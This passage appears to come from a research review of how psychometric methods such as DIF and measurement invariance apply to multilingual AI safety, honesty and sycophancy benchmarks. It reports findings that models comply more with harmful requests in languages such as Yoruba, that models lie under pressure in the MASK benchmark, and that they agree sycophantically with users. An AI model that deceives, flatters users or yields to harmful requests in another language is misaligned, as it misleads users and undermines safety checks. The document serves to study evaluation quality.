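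This makes it unlikely that disagreement between judges explains most shifts, but it doesn't rule out errors they share. If all three misread the same Bengali idiom, they would agree and be wrong. The higher disagreement on prompts with the largest shifts also doesn't prove that bad grading caused those shifts. Those prompts may produce more borderline replies, which are harder to grade.

Grading the same reply in several languages is a more direct test, because the model's behaviour stays fixed. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated replies from GPT-4o mini into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and had six judge models grade all the versions. For 56 replies to requests about violence and other overt harms, each judge was very consistent across languages on whether the model had refused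 (0.86 to 0.99 on a scale like that of κ), but less consistent on whether the reply was safe (0.37 to 0.80).

The judges were even less consistent when rating the safety of replies to requests for advice in fields such as finance. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi version of a reply as unsafe because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original as safe even though it lacked the same warning. The translations came from Google Translate, so translation errors may explain some of the inconsistency. A test that only scores refusals should be less affected by inconsistent judging than one that asks for a general verdict on safety.

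A judge model can also refuse to grade. In a trial for *AfriGuard*, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a grade for 36% of the unsafe prompts in African languages but 5% of their English translations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.1% of each. If a judge tends to skip the most harmful replies, the tested model will look safer than it is, especially in languages where the judge skips more.

Judges respond to superficial features too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges pairs of replies that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer. When the replies came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more with human graders were not necessarily less sensitive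 to such features.

The judges in that experiment are now old, and it didn't compare languages. But if models apologise more often in English than in Swahili, a judge with this weakness would make them look safer in English.

### Giving the judge its own term

The many-facet Rasch model is an extension of the 1PL model that includes the severity of whoever does the grading. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for summaries, subtracting the rater's severity from the quality of the summary. For a safety test in several languages, the equation could be

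ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β − γ − τ − ρ − ω

P is the probability that a judge marks the reply as safe. The terms θ, β, γ and τ mean the same as before, ρ is the judge's general severity, and ω is its extra severity in one language.

Suppose two judges grade the same replies, all equally safe. Judge A passes 90% of them in English and 85% in Swahili. Judge B passes 80% in English and 60% in Swahili. B is stricter than A by 0.81 logits in English and 1.33 in Swahili, so relative to A, it is about 0.5 logits stricter in Swahili than in English.

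The grades can't show whether B is too strict in Swahili or A is too lenient. They also can't reveal any extra severity in Swahili that both judges share, because it is included in γ. An analyst would need replies with known correct grades to settle either question. Finding judge errors that affect only one prompt would require another term in the equation, which an analyst could estimate only if several judges graded many replies to that prompt.

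The Rasch model also assumes that every prompt has the same discrimination, but jailbreak prompts differ widely in discrimination. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, rather than a reason to change the model. An analyst who mainly wants to separate judge errors from prompt shifts might do better adding the severity terms to a 2PL model.

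Severity can also change when a developer updates the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading in two languages, found that severity changed significantly in all five comparisons between versions of a judge, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If one version grades the English replies and another grades the Swahili ones, the change will look like a difference between the languages.

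### A test for each cause

An analyst can separate the causes by varying one factor at a time and checking whether the difference in behavior between languages changes. The table uses a hypothetical prompt that models refuse in English but often answer in Swahili.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Translate replies with known grades into Swahili and have the judge grade both versions | The grade changes although the content doesn't |
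| Translation | Have another translator write a new Swahili version without seeing the results | The shift disappears |
| Comprehension | In a separate session, ask each model to explain the Swahili request in English | Models that explain it wrongly show the shift, and the others don't |
| Culture | Replace a foreign reference with a local one, in both languages | Refusals rise in Swahili but not in English |

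The scoring test should come first, because a faulty judge would distort the results of the other tests. *BabelJudge* (2026) creates test cases without human grading by damaging a good reply, so the better version is known in advance. For a safety test, an analyst could pair a clear refusal with a copy that goes on to give the harmful details.

An analyst can also translate the suspect version back into English and test the models on it. For the hot-wiring prompt, this would mean asking models in English how to warm a car without switching the alarm off. If the judge marked many of those replies as unsafe too, the problem would lie in the altered question or the grading rather than in how the models handle Bengali.

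A large shift takes few replies to detect. If a new translation raised the share of safe replies from 43% to 91%, about a dozen independent replies per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A more typical shift, such as one from 84% to 95%, would require about 120 per version. The analyst should also collect new replies to the old version, for the same reason as with Allalouf's revised questions.

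More than one experiment may reduce the shift, since a prompt can be poorly translated and its responses also misjudged. If the shift persists in all four experiments, the most likely remaining explanation is that models resist this request less in Swahili.

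## Can DIF show that a test measures a different construct?

DIF alone can't show that a test measures a different construct. A DIF analysis matches models on one trait and then looks for prompts that depart from it, so it assumes that the English and Swahili versions measure the same trait. It can show that a prompt doesn't fit with the rest of the Swahili test, but not what the rest of the test measures, which might be resistance to harmful requests or a readiness to refuse anything that sounds alarming. To tell which, an analyst has to examine how replies to different prompts vary together and how they relate to measures outside the test.

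### Three levels of invariance

Psychometricians divide measurement invariance into levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both languages | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits, and which prompts depend on which trait | Weapons prompts form a trait of their own in Swahili but not in English |
| Metric | Also the discrimination of each prompt | Non-uniform DIF |
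| Scalar | Also the difficulty of each prompt | Uniform DIF |

Stricter levels of invariance allow more comparisons. Under metric invariance, a gap of 0.5 logits between two models means the same in English and in Swahili, so an analyst can compare gaps across the two languages. Comparing one model's safety level in English with its safety level in Swahili requires scalar invariance, at least for enough prompts to serve as anchors.

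DIF tests can refute metric and scalar invariance but not configural invariance, because they assume a single trait in each language. A test can also pass all three levels and still measure a different construct in each language. Suppose that English replies depend on a model's resistance to harm, while Swahili replies depend only on how strongly it reacts to alarming words. If each prompt happened to have the same discrimination and difficulty in both languages, both versions would fit the same one-trait model and no prompt would have DIF.

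Because the same models answer in both languages, an analyst can at least check whether they rank similarly on the two versions. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between θ estimates with different reference languages, which shows that the test-takers rank similarly across the ten languages. The test is therefore unlikely to measure a completely unrelated trait in one language. But two different traits can also correlate strongly, for example if developers who train hard for one also train hard for the other.

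### How a second trait produces DIF

In *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*, Shealy and Stout trace DIF to a second trait that an item also measures. One way to write this for a safety test is

P(safe) = σ(α₁θ + α₂η − d)

Here θ is resistance to harmful requests, and η is the second trait, such as understanding of slang. The weights of the two traits for this prompt are α₁ and α₂, and d sets how hard the prompt is overall. DIF appears if the response depends on η and the average η of models with the same θ differs between the two languages.

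Suppose θ = 1 and a prompt that uses slang has α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.8 and d = 0. If models' understanding of slang is 0 in English and −1 in Swahili, the chance of a safe response is σ(1) = 0.73 in English and σ(1 − 0.8) = 0.55 in Swahili. For a plainly worded prompt, α₂ = 0, so the chance is 0.73 in both languages.

The result of a DIF analysis depends on how many prompts draw on the second trait. The table shows three versions of a five-prompt test. In each, the second trait is general comprehension, which is one unit lower in Swahili. Each prompt that draws on this trait gives it a weight of 0.8. The analyst sets the median shift to zero.

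| Prompts that draw on comprehension | Extra difficulty in Swahili | DIF the analyst finds | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 5 only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | +0.8 for prompt 5 | 0 |
| All five | 0.8 for each | None | 0.8 |
| Prompts 1 to 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | −0.8 for prompt 5 | 0.8 |

In the first version, the test still measures resistance, apart from one prompt. In the second, every prompt measures a mixture of resistance and comprehension, but there is no DIF, because the replies alone don't fix the zero point of the scale. The third version is the most misleading, because the analyst flags the only prompt that measures resistance alone, and deleting it would make the test worse.

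DIF can also arise when a test measures no second trait in any useful sense. The dissertation *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?* simulates DIF in two ways, by moving an item's curve directly and by adding a second trait. It notes that DIF shows only that group membership influenced the measurement, which many rival hypotheses could explain. One such hypothesis is mistranslation. If a Bengali prompt mistakenly asks how to warm a car, every model is answering a different question from the intended one, and we learn nothing from that about what the other 314 prompts measure.

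Scattered faults like this also tend to cancel over a long test. If the prompt shifts were independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 logit, their average over 315 prompts would typically differ from zero by only about 0.06 logits. So a test can have widespread DIF and still measure one construct in both languages.

A second trait can cause correlations between replies that a mistranslation doesn't. If models differ in how well they understand Swahili slang, their replies to different slang prompts will be correlated, even among models with the same θ. DIF reflects the gap between languages in the average of the second trait, η, while factor analysis can detect how η varies between models. The gap and the variation can each occur without the other, so an analyst should look for both.

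### Looking for groups of prompts

Roussos and Stout, in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, propose starting with a hypothesis about the second trait. The analyst picks out a bundle of items that should draw on it and tests them together, which increases statistical power and makes a positive result easier to interpret. In a safety test, bilingual readers could mark every prompt that contains slang before anyone looks at the replies. The analyst would then use SIBTEST to check whether those prompts, as a group, are harder in Swahili for models with similar scores on the plainly worded prompts. Slang is a reasonable candidate because several of MultiJail's worst translations involved it.

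Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns without a hypothesis. They applied principal component analysis, which summarises a table by a few underlying patterns, to the shifts of the 275 non-anchor prompts in nine languages. Two components explained 53% of the variation. In the first, all nine languages moved together, so a prompt that was harder in one translation tended to be harder in the others.

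The first component is weak evidence of a second trait, because every translation's shift is measured against the same English version. If the ten versions of each prompt had independent oddities of equal size, the shifts in any two languages would correlate at 0.5, and the first component would explain about 56% of the variation. The second component loosely separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so some prompts behave differently in the low-resource languages as a group. Differences in comprehension could cause this, but so could poorer translation.

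### One factor or three?

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of traits, called factors, that could explain why some replies rise and fall together across models. Before fitting their equation, Zhang and colleagues used it to check that a single θ was reasonable. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation a factor accounts for. On MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, above their minimum ratio of 3. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

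The ratio on XSafety was only 3.31, which they call borderline. Part of the drop may be noise, because they collected only one reply per prompt there.

The choice of models may also have strengthened the first factor on MultiJail. Some Grok test-takers were far less safe than any from GPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Prompts that Grok answers and the others refuse will correlate strongly with each other, whatever their topic.

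Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated 134 models' levels on eight safety benchmarks and found more than one factor in the correlations between them. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They use three factors but are confident only that there are at least two, because their criteria give different results for the third.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What the benchmark rewards | Scoring |
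|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Judge models |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (at the opposite end) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Judge model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | True answers | Text-similarity program |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
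| | Health-ORSC | Appropriate handling of health-related requests | Phrase matching |

The factor names may be misleading. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both reward refusing harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The groups also closely match the scoring methods. The four benchmarks in the first group are the only ones scored by judge models, and the two in the third are the only ones scored by matching phrases. Some of the separation between factors could therefore come from the graders. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the names summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

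The two studies are compatible because a factor analysis can only find traits that its items cover. MultiJail consists of requests for which a refusal counts as safe. It has no separate set of harmless requests and doesn't score truthfulness, so it couldn't have revealed those differences. An exam of only addition problems would also show one dominant factor, even if mathematics involved several abilities.

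### Resistance or strictness?

The single factor in MultiJail may well be refusal strictness. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. When they fitted a single trait to all the items, OR-Bench-Hard lay at the opposite end from HarmBench. So adding harmless requests to MultiJail might show that its single factor measures how readily a model refuses requests, harmful or not, rather than produce a second factor.

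This matters for comparisons between languages. Suppose a model refuses requests at these rates:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 5% |
| Swahili | 95% | 40% |

A jailbreak test would rate the model safer in Swahili, even though the model is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. The difference in the log-odds of refusal between the two kinds of request falls from 5.1 to 3.3. If the extra strictness raised the log-odds of refusing every harmful prompt by the same amount, no prompt would have DIF.

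Greater strictness could explain Grok's results in Bengali. A rough check would use the 45 MultiJail prompts that GPT-5.2 rated as benign or mostly harmless. If Grok also refuses those more often in Bengali, greater strictness is a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between these ratings and the prompt shifts, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a general rise in strictness would change a model's level in the language without changing τ.

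Even in a well-designed test, the dominant factor can reflect something other than the intended construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed ability benchmarks from a public leaderboard of language models and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns added model size to the statistical model, this factor disappeared and the fit improved. In a safety test, a dominant factor might similarly reflect how much safety training each developer carried out. More training would raise scores on all prompts together, even if recognising a fraud request and recognising a weapons request were separate skills.

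### Do prompts discriminate equally well in each language?

Zhang and colleagues' equation can't test metric invariance, because it gives each prompt one discrimination value for all ten languages. If that assumption is wrong, a difference in discrimination can appear as a shift in difficulty. Suppose every Swahili prompt separates safer from less safe models only half as sharply as its English version. Halving α(θ − β) has the same effect as keeping α and halving both θ and β. Outside the anchor set, a prompt with an English difficulty of 2 would then seem to have a shift (τ) of −1, and one with a difficulty of −2 a shift of +1. An analyst would report uniform DIF even though only the discrimination had changed. A steady fall in τ as β rises would be one warning sign.

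The same loss of sharpness would make the least safe models look safer in Swahili and the safest models look less safe. Grok and GPT roughly fit this pattern, but DeepSeek doesn't, because it was among the safest and still looked slightly safer outside English.

The logistic regressions that Zhang and colleagues used to check their anchors do allow discrimination to differ. These regressions flagged the average prompt outside the anchor set for non-uniform DIF in 5.6 of nine languages. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 0.5 flags per prompt. Taken at face value, this means that metric invariance fails for most of these prompts in most languages.

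The true number is probably lower. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of a safe response rise in a straight line with the total score. Most models score near the top of the scale, where a small rise in score can mean a large rise in θ, so the real relation is likely to be curved. If models score lower in one language, this curve can appear in the results as a difference in discrimination. The count also doesn't measure how large the differences are.

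The clearest evidence on discrimination comes from the two ability tests that Dhar and colleagues analysed separately in each language. MGSM is a set of mathematics word problems in eleven languages, and Global MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in seven. The researchers found DIF in difficulty in 48.3% of the MGSM questions they tested and 31.8% of the Global MMLU questions. Across all tested questions, difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU.

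The languages agreed even less on discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates models. On MGSM, their agreement was 0.54 for difficulty under the 1PL model and 0.19 for discrimination under the 2PL model. These values correspond to average correlations between pairs of languages of about 0.50 and 0.10. A question's discrimination in English is therefore almost no help in predicting its discrimination in another language.

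Noise doesn't explain why the correlation between languages is only 0.10. Dhar and colleagues randomly split the 102 models into two halves and estimated each question's discrimination in both, within one language. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average, even though each half had only 51 models. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, estimates from all 102 models would have a reliability of about 0.76. If the true discriminations were the same in every language, the correlation between languages should be near 0.76.

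One possible reason is that translated questions measure comprehension as well as mathematics. A word problem that may separate models by their arithmetic in English may separate them by their ability to read Telugu when it is translated. That would change what the question measures, but Dhar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The MGSM results also show that a test can be consistent despite widespread DIF. Within a language, a random half of the questions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full test, with a correlation of about 0.96, which corresponds to about 0.84 between two separate halves. So the questions in each language still measured largely the same thing, whatever it was, although almost half of those tested for DIF showed it relative to English.

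The share of questions with DIF is also not a good measure of how much a construct has changed. In Global MMLU, the difficulty ranking of science and medical questions varied less across languages than that of other subjects. Yet science and technology questions had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. The rate depends partly on how precisely each question's difficulty can be estimated, because a small shift is easier to detect in a question that some models get right and others get wrong.

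These results may not carry over to safety tests. All the models were small by current standards, with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Also, a model has to understand every quantity in a mathematics question to answer it, but it can refuse a request about anthrax after recognising one word.

### A shared refusal direction

Researchers can also examine an open-weight model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. The average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction associated with refusal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared these directions in 14 languages and found them nearly parallel. When they changed a model's activations along the direction from one language, its tendency to refuse also changed in the other languages.

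This is good evidence that refusal in these models involves much the same process across languages such as German and Thai. But Wang and colleagues note that a model has to recognise harm before it refuses. Outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated. On a scale where higher values mean clearer separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English but between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. The gap was much smaller for Gemma 2 9B.

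Yoruba was an exception. The three models for which Wang and colleagues report rates by language complied with 57 to 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and less than 10% in English, and interventions that restored refusal in other languages worked less well in Yoruba. So a model may not use a shared direction in every language. The evidence is also weakest for languages with little training data, where it is most doubtful that a test measures the same construct.

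A shared direction can't separate resistance from strictness either, because a model presumably moves along the same direction whether it rightly refuses a harmful request or wrongly refuses a harmless one.

Zhang and colleagues cite research on refusal directions as independent support for their single factor, but a refusal direction describes what happens inside one model, whereas a factor describes how models differ from each other. Every model could have a single refusal direction while some recognised fraud better and others recognised weapons better, which would produce two factors. Conversely, models could use a separate mechanism for each type of harm and still show one factor if developers strengthened all the mechanisms together.

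### What evidence would show a change of construct?

The most direct evidence would be a separate factor analysis in each language. *Examining differential item functioning from a multidimensional IRT perspective* recommends examining the dimensions of the data in each subgroup as well as in the whole population. None of the three large studies did this for a safety test. Zhang and colleagues report one analysis of their pooled replies, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't compare languages. Dhar and colleagues fitted a separate model for each language, but always with a single trait. Configural invariance is therefore untested for refusals and jailbreak resistance.

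Pooling languages can easily hide a second factor. If 30 slang prompts depended on a separate trait only in Swahili, those Swahili versions would be about 1% of MultiJail's 3,150 prompt versions.

Separate analyses need many models. Even with 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues couldn't decide between two and three factors, and their most flexible analysis of single items had to estimate up to about 25,000 values. An analyst could simplify the task by averaging prompts into bundles, such as fraud, weapons, slang and harmless requests, and analysing the bundle scores. The analyst would first check whether the same factors appear in each language, then fit all languages together with equal loadings (the counterpart of discriminations), and finally with equal difficulties too, to see at which step the fit gets clearly worse.

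The bundles must include harmless requests and ideally a test of comprehension. If the harmful-request bundles correlated strongly with comprehension in Swahili but not in English, that would suggest that the test measures a different construct in Swahili, even if no single prompt had DIF. The grading must not produce this correlation, as it partly did in *AfriGuard*, where incoherent replies couldn't receive a high safety score.

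Another kind of evidence is how well each test predicts a model's behavior outside the test. A model's level on the Swahili test should predict how well it resists harmful requests that Swahili speakers write themselves, and how often skilled Swahili-speaking testers can get harmful help from it. It should not mainly predict how often the model refuses ordinary questions. If the English test predicted the English versions of the first two outcomes well, but the Swahili test predicted only refusals of ordinary questions, the two tests would be measuring different things.

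Survey researchers disagree about how much weight such links deserve. The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues argue that invariance tests reject useful constructs too readily, and that researchers should check whether a measure relates to other variables as expected. Their critics reply that comparing these relations across groups already assumes comparable measures. This objection applies here too. A judge model that misreads Swahili can distort both the test scores and the outcomes they are supposed to predict, so native speakers should score the outcomes.

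Reading the replies can help show why a model refused. Reviewers who don't know the models' scores could sort Swahili and English refusals of the same prompts into those that correctly identify the harm, those that react to a single word, and those that misunderstand the request. If 90% of English refusals identified the harm but only 40% of Swahili ones did, equal refusal rates would hide an important difference. Short refusals that give no reason would need a follow-up question, and the answer might not reflect what caused the refusal. A stronger check is to keep the alarming word but make the request harmless, then see whether the model still refuses in each language.

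## Can honesty tests be compared across languages?

Honesty tests are harder to compare across languages than jailbreak tests, because the replies also depend on how much a model knows in each language. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a DIF or invariance analysis of a multilingual honesty test. The closest work is Dhar and colleagues' analysis of translated mathematics and knowledge questions. Other studies compare overall rates, and their data show what a DIF analysis would have to account for.

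### Truthfulness, honesty and sycophancy

The term "honesty test" is used for tests of three different properties. An example from *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) shows how they differ. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, was asked who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". In English, it replied that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf, but without definite proof. In Basque, it named the psychologist Abraham Maslow.

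A truthfulness test compares an answer with the facts, so it would mark the answer "Maslow" as wrong. An honesty test compares the answer with what the model otherwise treats as true. A model that answers "Maslow" whenever someone asks in Basque is mistaken but not dishonest. A sycophancy test checks whether the model gives way to the user, for example by dropping that answer as soon as the user objects.

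*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced an English test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. The test gives a model a reason to say something false about a fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and the paper calls the model's consistent answer its belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A truthfulness score is therefore a poor substitute for an honesty score. TruthfulQA, the best-known truthfulness test, also fell outside the refusal factor in the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

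A DIF analysis would have to match models on something different for each property.

| Property | A reply passes if | What to match models on |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | It is true | The share of true answers in that language |
| Honesty | It agrees with the model's own neutral answers | How rarely the model contradicts itself in that language, where it has a stable answer |
| Sycophancy | The model keeps a correct answer when the user objects | How rarely it yields in that language, on questions it knows equally well |

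### TruthfulQA beyond English

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, for example about what happens if you cut an earthworm in half. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had professionals translate it into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and tested 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Six were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned versions trained to answer users.

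The models were scored in two main ways. The multiple-choice score is based on the total probability a model assigns to a set of true and false reference answers, and is the share assigned to the true ones. In the other method, a judge model evaluates the tested model's written answers.

| Average score (%) | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, multiple choice | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
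| Instruction-tuned, judge | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Base, judge | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base, share of informative replies | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |

For the instruction-tuned models, the gap between English and Basque is 6 points by multiple choice and 21 by the judge. Galician ranks first on one measure and fourth on the other. The judge's scores are probably closer to the truth, because when people graded three of these models on 100 questions, the gap also averaged 21 points. But the judge agreed with human graders less in Basque (κ of 0.60) than in the other languages (0.70 to 0.75), so the exact size of the Basque gap is uncertain.

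The base models scored eight points higher for truthfulness in Galician than in English, but TruthfulQA counts uninformative replies such as "I have no comment" as truthful, and these models gave them more often in Galician. If every uninformative reply was counted as truthful, the gap among informative replies was only one point, with 44% true in Galician and 43% in English. Incoherent replies cause the same problem in jailbreak tests.

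Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are smaller than expected, which is fair for Spanish but less so for Basque. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 71% in English but 41% in Basque. Averages over all 12 models also understate the gaps for Spanish, Catalan and Galician, because they include the base models' "no comment" replies.

The paper also divides the questions into 288 about universal knowledge, such as why chameleons change colour, and 529 that depend on a place or time. All the instruction-tuned models did better on the universal questions, some scoring close to 90%. The other questions may be harder in every language, so this gap alone is not evidence of DIF. A DIF analysis would match models by their scores on the universal questions, then test whether the other questions, as a group, are harder in Basque than those scores predict.

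Replacing the professional translations with machine translations hardly changed the scores. The Basque average, for example, rose from 55.1% to 56.1%. But about 100 answers per experiment received a different verdict, often because of a synonym, and the total stayed stable because the changes went in both directions. Some of these verdicts might also have changed if the models had answered the same translation twice. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) reports that native speakers judged 96.4% of GPT-4's translations of TruthfulQA correct. Even a 3% error rate, however, would affect about 25 questions.

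### Results for newer models

For *Uhura* (2024), Bayes, Azime and colleagues translated TruthfulQA into six African languages. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model overall, gave true answers to 82.5% of the questions in English, 72.2% in Swahili and 64.9% in Amharic. The models tested also answered school science questions in each language, so their truthfulness can be compared at roughly equal levels of knowledge. GPT-4o scored 87% on science and 63% on truthfulness in Swahili, close to Llama 3.1 8B's 85% and 60% in English. That suggests GPT-4o's lower truthfulness in Swahili comes from weaker knowledge or comprehension, rather than a particular tendency to repeat myths. This explanation fits o1-preview less well. It scored 96% on science in Swahili, but its truthfulness there was 8 to 12 points below that of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English, where each scored 95% on science.

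By 2025, the gap between languages had closed for at least one model. In *KatotohananQA*, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) gave seven models 790 TruthfulQA questions in English and Filipino, each with a choice between one true and one false answer. GPT-5 scored 97.7% in both languages. DeepSeek V3 scored 84.7% in English but 57.2% in Filipino, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The seven models averaged 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino.

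The gap ranged from 2.6 points for superstitions to 29.6 for logical falsehoods. The ranking of categories depends on the scale, so these figures alone don't establish DIF. The table compares two categories in three ways. The last column assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so that P = 0.5 + 0.5σ(θ − β).

| Category | English | Filipino | Gap in points | Gap in logits | Gap in logits, allowing for guesses |
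|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 70.0% | 55.7% | 14.3 | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| Stereotypes | 98.2% | 91.7% | 6.5 | 1.61 | 1.69 |

The gap for education is more than twice the gap for stereotypes in percentage points, less than half of it in logits, and about the same after allowing for guessing. A DIF analysis of a two-choice test therefore needs a model with a guessing term. It would also need more questions per category, because only 10 questions cover education. Nery and colleagues found significant differences in 26 of 37 categories with McNemar's test, but it doesn't adjust for the overall drop in scores in Filipino.

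The newest results come from *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 TruthfulQA questions in each of six languages. The share of correct answers ranged from 73% in Russian to 80% in French, with 79% in English. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. All six languages are well resourced, so the results provide little evidence about languages like Swahili.

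### When the right answer depends on the place

One TruthfulQA question is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US, and the correct answer in the key is "nothing." The question names the country, so the same answer is correct in Basque, although a model may be less accurate about US law when it answers in Basque. Comparing scores across languages is harder when a question doesn't name the country. Suppose a translator puts "Is it legal to burn the national flag?" into a language spoken mainly in a country that bans flag burning, but keeps the American answer, "yes." A model that answers "no" based on the local law is marked wrong, while a model that guesses at random is marked right half the time.

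In that language, the question would have a negative discrimination, because more knowledgeable models would do worse on it. This is an extreme case of non-uniform DIF, and some analyses would miss it. For example, the 2PL model that Dhar and colleagues fitted allows only positive discriminations, so it can't represent a negative one. An analyst should check the simple correlation between each question and the total score in each language before fitting a model.

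Test makers can repair such a question in two ways. They can name the country in every version, which keeps the answer key constant but makes the test measure knowledge of that country. Or they can write a local key with help from someone who knows the local facts. The question is then more relevant to local users, but it is no longer the same item and can't serve as an anchor. Keys can also go out of date. If a law changes, an old key marks well-informed models wrong in every language, so comparing languages may not reveal the error.

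Even when the answer key is right, translators have to decide how much of the original culture to keep. Nery and colleagues left "eating an apple a day" in English inside the Filipino question, while Calvo Figueras and colleagues translated the proverb literally. The English words may help a model recognise the saying, so it could answer differently in Filipino and Basque for a reason unrelated to either language. Another question asks what all "truthers" know. The Iberian versions use the phrase for "conspiracy theorists" instead, which probably makes the trap easier to see. Bayes and colleagues let translators skip unsuitable questions, which left 786 in Zulu and 817 in Yoruba, so a fair comparison would use only the questions that exist in both.

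### Agreement in only one language

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) asked models in six languages whether they agreed with 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They presented each opinion as the view of "one of my friends". They counted a prompt as language-exclusive sycophancy if the model agreed in exactly one language, which happened for 10% of the prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 31% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with GPT-4o mini. That language was most often Arabic for Claude and GPT, and Chinese for Gemini.

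Chance alone can produce high values of the measure, although it resembles a test for DIF in picking out prompts that get a different response in one language. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of agreeing with any prompt in any language. The chance that it agrees in exactly one of six languages is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 35%, even though language has no effect on its responses. An overall shift between languages can also produce high values. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the prompts in Arabic and 18% in English. If Arabic made agreement more likely by the same number of logits for every prompt, the model would agree with many borderline prompts only in Arabic, though none would have DIF.

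It's also doubtful whether the study measures sycophancy. The opinion belongs to a friend, so a model that agrees isn't necessarily yielding to the user. A model might well defend some of the opinions on its own, such as the view that men and women should have equal rights, which Claude agreed with. The study does show that the stance these models take on contested topics depends on the language, which matters to users but is a different property from sycophancy.

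### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, used a much larger test, with 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in 38 languages. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and invites agreement. Each prompt had two prepared replies, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't. Shah and colleagues calculated which reply had the higher probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under each of six open models. The models, which had 7 to 24 billion parameters, didn't write replies themselves.

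The models preferred the agreeing reply in 21 to 37% of cases in well-resourced languages. In five languages that are nearly absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao, the range was 35 to 57%. Mistral 7B had one of the largest increases, from 28% to 57%. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group (mostly Indian languages) as in the well-resourced one, but its rate rose to 57% in the five least-resourced languages.

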